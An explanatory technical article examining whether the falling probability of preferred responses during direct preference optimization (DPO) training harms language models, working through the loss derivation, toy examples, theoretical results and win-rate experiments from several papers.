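# Does a Falling Chosen-Response Likelihood Harm Models Trained with Direct Preference Optimization?

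## What falls during DPO training, and what would count as harm

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, teaching it to favour the one a judge preferred. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate reward model on human judgements and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. Developers of open models quickly adopted it, and some still use it. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert cites Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, as examples and describes DPO as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

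Counterintuitively, DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response during training, and researchers disagree about whether this does any harm.

### Preference pairs and the loss

Each preference pair contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In a short example from the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open implementation of DPO, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real responses are often paragraphs long. The judge who picks the better response may be a person or a strong model. Developers either sample both responses from the model they are about to train (on-policy pairs) or take them from elsewhere (off-policy pairs).

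Before DPO, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given responses, often the chosen responses from the same pairs. They then freeze a copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which DPO measures every change. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, starts out identical to the reference model.

The chosen likelihood is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen response. The model computes it by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or fragments of words). The product is tiny for all but very short responses, so researchers report its logarithm, which can be in the negative hundreds.

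The DPO loss comes out of RLHF's own objective. RLHF looks for the policy (the model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses) with the highest expected reward $r(x,y)$, less a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

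The best policy reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes them sum to one. Solving for the reward, and leaving the prompt $x$ out of the notation from here on, gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of judges, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels $Z$. That is a relief, because computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible response. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, what remains is

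$$\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

averaged over the pairs. The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward and $m$ is the margin. A large β keeps the trained model near the reference model; a small β permits more movement.

### What the margin leaves out

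The loss depends only on the margin. The cancellation that makes DPO practical also removes the absolute level of both probabilities from the objective, along with every response outside the pair. So the loss can shrink while both likelihoods fall, as long as the rejected one falls further. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that, because probabilities sum to one, any probability the pair loses must go to responses that the data do not contain.

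A toy case shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses: the chosen one, the rejected one, and two that appear in no pair, a better response than the chosen one and a bad response that is worse than the rejected one. Let β be 0.1. The last row of the table gives each policy's win rate against the reference model, which is how often a response drawn from the policy is better than one drawn from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win.

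| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Better, unseen | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Bad, unseen | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Win rate | 50% | 84% | 29% | 48% |

For policies A and B, the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0.1 × log(0.20/0.30), about −0.04, and the rejected response has 0.1 × log(0.02/0.30), about −0.27. The difference is 0.23, which gives a loss of 0.585, down from 0.693 at the start. The chosen likelihood fell by a third under both policies, but most of the time A now gives the best answer and B gives the worst. Policy C has the same loss and its chosen likelihood rose, yet it is slightly worse than the model it started from.

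This example shows what the loss permits, which may differ from what training does. If training could adjust the four responses' scores independently, gradient descent on this pair would raise the chosen response's likelihood. But a neural network shares its parameters across all responses, so a step that lowers one response's likelihood can also lower others', and no term in the loss prevents this.

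*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a similar example with three possible responses. One policy has a lower DPO loss than another (about 0.59 against 0.64) but also a lower win rate (0.69 against 0.70), and it has moved further from the initial model. The difference in win rate is tiny, but one case is enough to show that a lower loss does not guarantee a better model.

### How common the fall is

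Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses fall. Because the definition uses an average, some chosen responses may become more likely even when displacement occurs.

The fall in chosen-response likelihood is common enough that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) cites eleven papers for it. That count doesn't show how often the fall happens, and runs in which nothing unusual happens are less likely to be published. Still, the Hugging Face documentation says that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely. *ACPO* (2026) also reports the fall in a model trained on images and text,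 where the implicit reward of the chosen response rose briefly and then declined steadily.

The size of the fall varies widely between studies. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results for GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, trained for a thousand passes over the same 100 pairs, which is far more than usual. The average chosen log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and the rejected one from −258.9 to −436.9. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M for five or six passes and found that log-probability fell by 11.90 log units for chosen responses and 26.35 for rejected ones. The typical chosen response therefore became roughly 147,000 times less probable.

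The same experiments include a real counterpart to the toy case. Two other training methods, IPO (a variant with a bounded target for the margin) and the gated method that Mouiche and Bahi propose, both widened the gap between chosen and rejected log-probabilities by 8.48, so the size of the gap alone would not have distinguished them. IPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 0.95 and that of unrelated responses by 7.82, while the gated method raised the log-probability of chosen responses by 1.17 and lowered that of unrelated responses by only 1.42.

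### Three views of the fall

One view is that the fall is expected and may even be necessary for improvement. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues from a token-level analysis that the chosen likelihood should decrease when SFT on the chosen responses comes first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares the fall with win rates and concludes that decreasing likelihoods are "not necessarily an issue for performance", but adds that past some point quality declines as the likelihood continues to fall.

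On the damage view, the fall is harmful or at least a sign of harm. Mouiche and Bahi hold that DPO keeps pushing down rejected responses that are already very improbable, and that this lowers the probability of both chosen and unrelated responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones, including answers with the opposite meaning. In the toy case, displacement is benign under policy A and catastrophic under policy B.

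The by-product view is that we can infer little from the fall alone. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that neither a higher chosen likelihood nor a wider gap between chosen and rejected likelihoods reliably improves performance. They also found that a slightly lower chosen likelihood tends to go with more varied output and better generalisation, which is close to the expected-fall view. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the exact impact in practice is "not well known".

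These views overlap, and they can all fit the same training curves. They imply different results for a hypothetical experiment that uses the same model and the same pairs but stops the chosen likelihood from falling, with everything else unchanged. If the damage view is right, the model should turn out better. If the expected-fall view is right, it should turn out no better and perhaps worse, because holding the chosen likelihood in place also holds the model near its starting point. If the fall is only a by-product, stopping it should make no difference, and any change in quality would have to come from something else the experimenter disturbed.

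### Outcomes that can show harm

The usual test of quality is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge, normally another language model, prefers the model's response to a baseline response. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, which compares the model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a strong baseline. Shi and colleagues used a similar measure, win probability, in which a reward model scores both responses and $\sigma$ of the difference in scores is the probability that the trained model wins. These results depend on the judge and baseline, so models that score 60% in different papers may be quite different.

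Accuracy on reasoning benchmarks can be measured without a judge, because a mathematics problem has an answer to check against. One would also most expect a fall in chosen-response likelihood to hurt here. Mathematics problems have few correct responses, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes when it cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to degrade mathematics and reasoning. A request for a summary has many good responses, so probability that leaves one of them can easily move to another.

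Length alone does not make a response worse, but judges tend to favour longer responses, and DPO can amplify a bias towards wordiness in the preference pairs. A model may therefore raise its win rate by writing more, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate.

Harm also needs a point of comparison. Suppose a run's win rate rises from 50% to 60% and then drops to 55%, while the chosen likelihood falls throughout. The final model is better than the reference model but worse than its own earlier checkpoint. The drop from 60% to 55% is over-optimisation if the loss was still improving at the time. To judge whether the falling likelihood harmed the model, we would have to compare its final win rate with the one the same run would have reached if the likelihood had not fallen.

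### Correlation and cause

Most of the measurements in this dispute are correlational. A researcher saves checkpoints during training, records the chosen likelihood and the win rate at each, and looks at how the two change together. But the rejected likelihood, the margin, the distance from the reference model and often the length of the responses also change during training, so the effect of the chosen likelihood is hard to isolate.

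Comparing separate runs does not remove the problem. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes with seven values of β. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model. This movement can lower the chosen likelihood, and beyond a certain distance it also lowers the win rate. Likelihood and win rate would then be correlated even if likelihood had no effect on win rate. The opposite error is also possible. Early in training, the model may be improving for other reasons while the falling likelihood slightly harms it, and the curves would then make the fall look useful.

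Interventional evidence comes from deliberately changing the chosen likelihood. The most common method is to add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, an extra loss that raises the probability of the chosen response. Another is to change the preference pairs so that the likelihood does not fall. Both methods also change other things. For example, an NLL term further trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, which could itself improve accuracy. The case for a causal effect is stronger when interventions with different side effects produce similar results.

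Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, shows that a model can suffer serious damage without a fall in its chosen likelihood. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a length-normalised form of DPO plus an SFT term, which serves as the NLL term. The chosen reward stayed roughly flat, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from suppressing rejected responses. On three tasks built around financial filings, accuracy fell by 0.55 points for extracting fields, 3.52 for writing structured tool calls, and 30 for sorting queries under one of five labels. The preference pairs contained no sorting examples, and the log-probability of the correct labels on that task did fall, by 1.47 per token, so a steady likelihood on the training pairs had not protected correct answers elsewhere. Yuan ran no version without the SFT term and names no cause, so it is unclear whether the model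 would have done better or worse at sorting if the chosen likelihood had been free to fall.

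## Why theory expects the likelihood to fall, and what it leaves open

The argument that the chosen likelihood is expected to fall rests on a short derivation in *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., April 2024). The derivation is correct, and it explains why the likelihood so often falls when SFT on the chosen responses comes before DPO. But it doesn't show which responses gain the lost probability, and that determines whether the fall does harm.

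### DPO one token at a time

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice that earns a single reward. But a language model writes a response token by token, and Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO again to match this, treating the response as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Each token earns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, which may be zero, and the Bradley–Terry judge compares two responses by their total rewards.

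Reinforcement learning describes problems like this with two functions. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the best policy can expect after choosing token $a$ in state $s$, allowing for the penalty for leaving the reference model. $V^*(s)$ is the value of the state before the choice. With a penalty of size β, the two functions and the best policy are related by

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$$

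The second formula is a softmax, the same function a language model uses to turn its logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) into probabilities. So the logits, multiplied by β, can serve as Q-values. Every language model is therefore the best policy for some reward function, though perhaps a very odd one. DPO adjusts the logits until that reward function matches the judge's choices.

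The next step connects Q-values to rewards. The value of choosing a token is the token's own reward, plus a term for how likely the reference model was to write it, plus the value of the state it leads to:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Once the response has ended, $V^*$ is zero. Substituting this into the softmax formula gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

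The left side is the implicit reward of a single token. The right side is the token's reward plus the change it made to the response's prospects, so a token that spoils a promising response has a negative implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a Reddit post about a job offer. They took a correct summary and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. These edits changed a DPO-trained model's implicit rewards for the false tokens but hardly changed them for the others. The example is hand-picked, but it shows that the per-token reading can be meaningful in a real model.

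Adding up the implicit rewards of all the tokens in a response $y$ cancels every intermediate state value and leaves

$$\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(y)-V^*(s_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the total reward and $V^*(s_0)$ is the value of the bare prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ drops out of the margin, just as $\beta\log Z$ did in the original derivation. In fact the two are the same quantity. This gives the implicit reward a simple meaning. For the best policy, it is the amount by which a response beats the value of its prompt, and it is negative for every response that falls short. A chosen response only had to beat one other response, so it may well fall short.

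Rafailov and colleagues argue that implicit rewards need not rise as training succeeds, though someone used to reinforcement learning might expect them to. Their reason is that DPO fits a reward function to comparisons and does not train a policy to collect more reward.

### Why the average implicit reward falls

The argument for the fall itself needs none of the token-level machinery. Sample responses from the reference model and average their implicit rewards:

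$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The forward KL divergence on the right is by definition the reference model's average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$. Inverting the fraction changes the sign of the logarithm, which completes the proof. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, so the average implicit reward starts at zero and becomes negative once the model changes. Any model that differs from the reference model therefore gives the reference model's own samples a lower average log-probability than the reference model does.

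This argument covers samples from the reference model, but the dispute is about chosen responses. If SFT on the chosen responses works perfectly, the reference model's samples have the same distribution as those responses, so an average over one is also an average over the other. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the chosen likelihood must then fall. Two months later, in *Scaling Laws*, Rafailov and colleagues wrote the step from samples to chosen responses as an approximation, which is more accurate because SFT never fits perfectly.

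It is easy to work out how much the imperfection matters. Let $p_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses. Adding and subtracting $\log p_w$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The first term on the right measures how badly the reference model fits the chosen responses. The average can rise by at most this amount before it has to fall, so it can rise further when the fit is poor. If SFT is perfect, the term is zero and the average can only fall.

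### The test with and without SFT

Rafailov and colleagues checked the prediction on Pythia 2.8B, an open model they trained on the TL;DR dataset to summarise Reddit posts. When they ran SFT first, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. When they skipped SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend and the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed above zero, so these responses had become more likely than under the reference model. Contrastive preference learning, a related method for general decision problems, behaved similarly on a robot bin-picking dataset, where implicit rewards rose if SFT did not come first.

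Both results fit the formula, since a model that has never imitated the chosen responses can still make them much more likely. This is decent evidence for the explanation of the fall, although it comes from one language model and one text dataset. It isn't evidence that the fall is harmless, because the comparison measures implicit rewards, not summary quality. Skipping SFT also changes DPO's starting model, so any difference in quality would have been hard to attribute to the likelihood.

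### Distance without direction

The forward-KL identity holds for every change to the model, good or bad, so the average log-ratio under the reference model measures how far the model has moved but not whether it has improved. In the four-response example, this average is about −1.14 for policy A, which usually gives the best answer, and about −0.82 for policy B, which usually gives the worst. Anyone who took a smaller fall as a sign of a healthier model would choose B. For policy C, the average is about −0.39, even though the chosen response became more likely.

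Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO after SFT lowers the likelihood of all the data "in favor of extrapolated responses, which could cause over-fitting". In an appendix to *Scaling Laws*, they add that a little extrapolation may be necessary to reach the best policy but that too much may hurt. This position is more cautious than the claim that likelihoods should decrease, which *From r to Q* uses as the heading for this argument.

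The toy example is misleading about how much probability a fall frees. Its chosen response starts with a probability of 0.30, so the fall visibly frees probability for other responses. A real response of a few hundred tokens may start at $e^{-247}$, as the average chosen response did in the GPT-2 Medium run, and losing all of that frees practically nothing. A fall in real training matters because the chosen responses may be typical of what the reference model writes. If they are, and they all become $e^{20}$ times less likely, the trained model has almost entirely stopped writing that kind of text. If they came from another source and SFT never brought the model close to them, the same fall could leave the model's output much as it was.

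### When the ideal policy lowers the chosen likelihood

To know whether a fall is an improvement, we need a target to compare the model with. The natural one is the ideal policy from the RLHF objective, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward. It lowers the chosen likelihood exactly when

$$r(y_w) < \beta\log Z, \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the same condition as in the token-level derivation, since $\beta\log Z$ is the value of the prompt. This value, which we will call the threshold, is an average of the rewards available under the reference model, weighted towards the high ones, so it is never below the ordinary average. The forward-KL identity follows because the average response from the reference model has a reward below the threshold and therefore loses probability.

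Suppose the four responses in the toy example have rewards of 1 (chosen), 0 (rejected), 3 (better, unseen) and −1 (bad, unseen). The table shows the ideal policy for three values of β. In the last column, β = 1 and the better response has a reward of only 1, the same as the chosen one.

| | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1, better response worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
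| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Better, unseen | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Bad, unseen | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Threshold | | 0.71 | 1.17 | 1.88 | 0.40 |

With β = 1, the ideal policy lowers the chosen response's probability from 0.30 to 0.25 because the better response takes most of the probability. This happens even though the chosen response's reward is well above the reference model's average of 0.3. If the better response has a reward of only 1, the threshold drops to 0.40 and the chosen response's probability rises to 0.54. The preference pair and its reward gap are the same in both cases, so whether the chosen response's probability should fall depends on the responses outside the pair.

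The threshold also depends heavily on β. A small β pushes it towards the highest reward available, so nearly every response except the best should lose probability. Pipano and colleagues trained with β = 0.01 and describe it as a standard choice for their setting. Even with β = 0.1, the ideal policy in the example would give the chosen response a probability of about six in a billion. A steep fall in likelihood therefore doesn't prove that a model has moved away from the ideal policy.

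The ideal policy never lowers the probability of a response that has the highest available reward, because the threshold cannot exceed that reward. If a mathematics problem has one right answer and the reward depends only on getting it, every correct solution has the highest reward, so a fall in the probability of a correct chosen solution is a departure from the ideal policy. A chosen summary may only have been better than one other summary, so a fall in its probability could be consistent with the ideal policy.

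The ideal policy also gives each response a definite likelihood, at which the fall should stop. In one run, Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, and 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data continued to do so in each of the next three. When they trained the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on a different dataset, UltraFeedback, the share was 35.57%. A fall that continues for four passes looks more like drift than convergence, but the model could still be converging, because with such a small β the ideal likelihood could be far below any the model reached.

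### Many policies with the same loss

All of this defends DPO only if DPO reaches the ideal policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that it does when it has unlimited comparisons of responses sampled from the reference model and the network can represent the ideal policy. If the network can't represent the ideal policy, DPO can end up with a worse policy than the best one the network could represent, even with unlimited data. They construct a case where collecting new comparisons during training does not fix this.

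Limited data causes a separate problem. They study a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a separate reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to about $k\log d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's figure is roughly fourteen times smaller, ignoring constants. The result concerns the quality of the final policy, not the chosen likelihood, but it weakens any defence of the fall that assumes training reaches the ideal policy.

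The more basic difficulty is that real preference data cover hardly any of the possible responses. The version of TL;DR in *Scaling Laws* has 92,000 pairs, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token responses. Rafailov and colleagues formalize this problem in a proposition. A vector $v$ lists the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for every possible prompt and response. Each preference pair is a row of a matrix $Q$ (unrelated to the Q-values above), with +1 in the column of the chosen response, −1 in the column of the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. The DPO loss depends on $v$ only through the product $Qv$, which lists the margins before multiplication by β. Since $Q$ has far fewer rows than columns, many changes $u$ to $v$ satisfy $Qu=0$ and so leave the loss unchanged.

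The proposition assumes that at least one of these changes involves only responses that occur in the data, and that every prompt has some response that does not. Under these conditions, the loss has infinitely many minima that give probability to unseen responses. The proof starts from any minimum and applies such a change to lower the probability of some responses in the data. It then raises the probability of an unseen response so that the probabilities again sum to one. Neither step changes the margins, so the loss stays the same.

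The paper's smallest example has one prompt and three responses. Two judges compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ and disagree, and nobody looks at $y_3$. The best DPO can do is treat $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieve this, and so do probabilities arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1), which can't be reached exactly because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The second policy almost always answers with the unseen $y_3$, which may be as good as policy A's response or as bad as policy B's.

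Rafailov and colleagues describe the first condition as the harder one to meet and use disagreement between judges to meet it. That makes the problem sound rarer than it is, since the margin doesn't depend on the absolute level of the two probabilities whether or not judges disagree. Disagreement gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin. With a single undisputed pair, the loss keeps shrinking as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, and *Rethinking DPO* shows that this happens for any chosen-response probability above zero.

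In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version that doesn't require contradictory judgements. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, it will still do so after we multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a given prompt by one common factor and give the remaining probability to unseen responses in any way. In the table above, the ideal policy for β = 1 gives the chosen response 0.25 and the rejected response 0.09. Dividing both by ten and giving everything else to the bad response produces a policy that is wrong about 97% of the time but has exactly the same loss as the ideal one, even with unlimited comparisons of the same two responses.

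### An objective that favours the fall

The DPO loss permits the chosen-response likelihood to fall, and Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from an objective that favours a fall. The RLHF objective penalises departures from the reference model across all possible responses, whereas their altered version penalises them only on the responses in the preference data. Minimising the DPO loss is therefore as consistent with the altered objective as with the original.

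The best policies under the altered objective are quite different. The penalty is a sum of terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,t\log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old. Each term is lowest at $t=1/e$, about 0.37, rather than at $t=1$. This does no harm when the penalty covers all responses, because probability taken from one response has to go to another that is also penalized. When the penalty leaves out unseen responses, the best policy cuts the probability of the responses in the data and gives it to the most rewarding unseen response. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the best policy cuts every response in the data to at most $1/e$ of its reference probability.

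The last column of the table shows how large the difference can be. With β = 1 and an unseen response as good as the chosen one, the original objective raises the chosen response's probability from 0.30 to 0.54. The altered objective lowers that probability to 0.11 and the rejected response's to 0.04, and gives the remaining 0.85 to the unseen response. Both policies have a margin of exactly 1, so they have the same loss.

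The altered policy has the higher average reward because its probability goes to an unseen response that is good. The danger is that a model trained on the comparisons cannot reliably find that response, because they contain no information about unseen responses. Pipano and colleagues also caution that their analysis covers the best solutions but not how training moves towards them. It shows that the chosen response's likelihood can fall when the DPO loss is perfectly optimised, but not that DPO must cause a fall.

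### The tree experiment

Rafailov and colleagues then looked at where the probability goes in a setting small enough to track every possible response. They built a tree in which the model chooses one of three branches at each step, much as a language model chooses a token, and every path leads to the same end. They first trained a small recurrent neural network to imitate three demonstration paths, as in SFT, and then trained it on a single preference for one demonstration over another. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a hinge loss), each with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

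All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the preference data, where it tended to collect on a few paths. The paths in the pair often lost probability during training. The DPO results were noisy. One run seemed to keep a good deal of probability on the chosen path, so the experimenters repeated it three times and again got noisy curves. They take the noise as a sign that the loss has many solutions and that training can end in different ones. This is reasonable, though an unstable training set-up would also produce noisy curves.

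The experiment shows that the problem also occurs outside large language models, but it does not show that the problem causes damage. Although the paper describes the result as incorrect extrapolation, the paths have no rewards apart from the one preference, so there is no way to tell whether the paths that gained probability were better or worse than the chosen one. A single preference is also an extreme case, which the experimenters picked to exaggerate the shortage of data.

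*Rethinking DPO* has a similar experiment with a similar limitation. It uses four prompts with four responses each, a small randomly initialised network, and one preference pair per prompt. DPO did not suppress some of the unseen responses, most clearly for two of the prompts. The paper counts this as a failure because it treats the chosen response as the right answer, which makes every unseen response a mistake. Those who defend the fall in likelihood reject that assumption.

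The token-level derivation suggests another reason why unseen text might gain too much probability. The value of a state sums over every possible next token, including tokens that never appear in the data at that point, and the model's estimates for those tokens may be badly wrong. When β is small, $\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$ is close to the largest Q-value, so a single overestimate can set the value of the whole state. Rafailov and colleagues compare this to a well-known failure of reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, in which a policy comes to favor actions whose estimated values were never checked. They offer this as an interpretation and do not test it separately. If it is right, a small β makes the fall larger under the ideal policy and also makes it more likely that the probability moves to unseen text whose value is overestimated.

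### How training picks a solution

Since the loss leaves so much open, the outcome depends on how gradient descent changes the network. The push on the chosen response is upwards, but shared parameters can reverse it, and the gradient shows when. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, meaning the directions in which the network's parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. In the form that Mouiche and Bahi give, a DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, with a positive weight $c=\beta\sigma(-m)$ that shrinks as the margin grows. For a small step of size $\eta$, the effect on the chosen response is approximately

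$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\approx \eta c\left(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

The first term raises the likelihood of the chosen response, as intended. The second is a side effect of lowering the likelihood of the rejected response, and it is large when the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way, as they would if they shared most of their wording. The chosen response's likelihood falls when the side effect is larger than the intended increase.

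That can happen only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$. SFT on the chosen responses tends to make $g_w$ the shorter of the two, because a response that the model already fits well has a smaller gradient. So SFT makes a fall more likely through this mechanism as well as through the forward-KL identity. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a compatible theorem, which states that the change in each probability depends on the initial probabilities of the two responses and on how their gradients align. In the training run plotted in the paper, the chosen log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected one fell throughout. We would expect an early rise if SFT had left some room for improvement.

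Real training uses many pairs, and their side effects add up. Without side effects, the likelihood of a chosen response should rise, as the toy case suggested. Kim and colleagues prove this for any response that appears only once in the data, as the chosen one. A gradient step raises a response's likelihood if the response wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the current model implies. Such a response has won all its comparisons, and the share the model implies is always below 100%.

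Kim and colleagues checked this on a language model. After one step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. After one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarity in meaning between responses. The difference between the two results supports this explanation, but they did not vary the similarity while holding the number of pairs fixed, so the size of its contribution is unknown. The rest of their theory uses a simple linear model without such similarities.

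This account complicates the expected-fall view. The ideal policy lowers the likelihood of a chosen response in order to give more probability to a better one. Gradient descent can also lower it because the response resembles rejected responses, including those to other prompts, whether or not a better response exists. Both can happen in the same run, and the curve of the chosen likelihood would look the same.

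Some theory does predict where the probability ends up. Ren and Sutherland (2025) analysed what Yuan and others call the squeezing effect. As Yuan summarises it, the push against rejected responses dominates DPO's gradient and concentrates probability on whichever token is already the most likely at each position. Mouiche and Bahi report the same pattern in Pythia-410M, where probability gathered on high-confidence outputs. On this account, probability moves to the continuation that was already most likely under the model, which the judge may never have seen. If that continuation is better than the chosen response, squeezing produces something like policy A, and if it is worse, something like policy B. The same fall could therefore help a strong starting model and harm a weak one.

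## Win rates measured as the chosen likelihood falls

Researchers can't predict from theory where the lost probability goes in a real model, but they can compare the quality of checkpoints as the likelihood falls. Two groups did this on a large scale in 2024, and both found that quality peaks partway through the fall. Their results fit the expected-fall view before the peak and the damage view after it.

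### Summaries by Pythia models

For *Scaling Laws*, published in June 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR. Each model went through SFT and then one pass over the preference pairs. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, whose losses are also functions of the margin $m$. IPO's loss, $(m-1)^2$, is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it. SLiC's loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, is zero once the margin reaches 1. They tried seven values of β for each loss and model size, for 63 combinations in total.

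GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones. Rafailov and colleagues randomised the order of the two summaries because a judge can favour a summary for its position. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small difference between two checkpoints is weak evidence, and the pattern across dozens of runs is more reliable.

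They first plotted win rates against the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, averaged over the trained model's own responses. For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as this divergence grew. Most runs with a small β reached their highest win rates within the first 25% of the data, then got worse while the divergence kept growing. The first 25% of the data took about 180 training steps, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150 of them.

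Rafailov and colleagues then plotted win rates against the fall in likelihood instead of the divergence. The horizontal axis is the square root of the average drop in the chosen responses' log-probability on held-out pairs, so a drop of 25 log units appears at 5. The curves had much the same shape as before, with win rates rising at first and dipping after a threshold. They conclude that falling likelihoods "are even necessary for improvement".

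The experiment gives only weak support for calling the fall "necessary." SFT had already brought the models close to the chosen summaries, so by the forward-KL identity almost any further change, including one that improved the model, would lower the average likelihood of those summaries. The plot also couldn't show a run whose chosen likelihood rose, because its position would be the square root of a negative number. The results do show that a model can improve while its chosen likelihood falls, so a fall alone doesn't mean that training has gone wrong.

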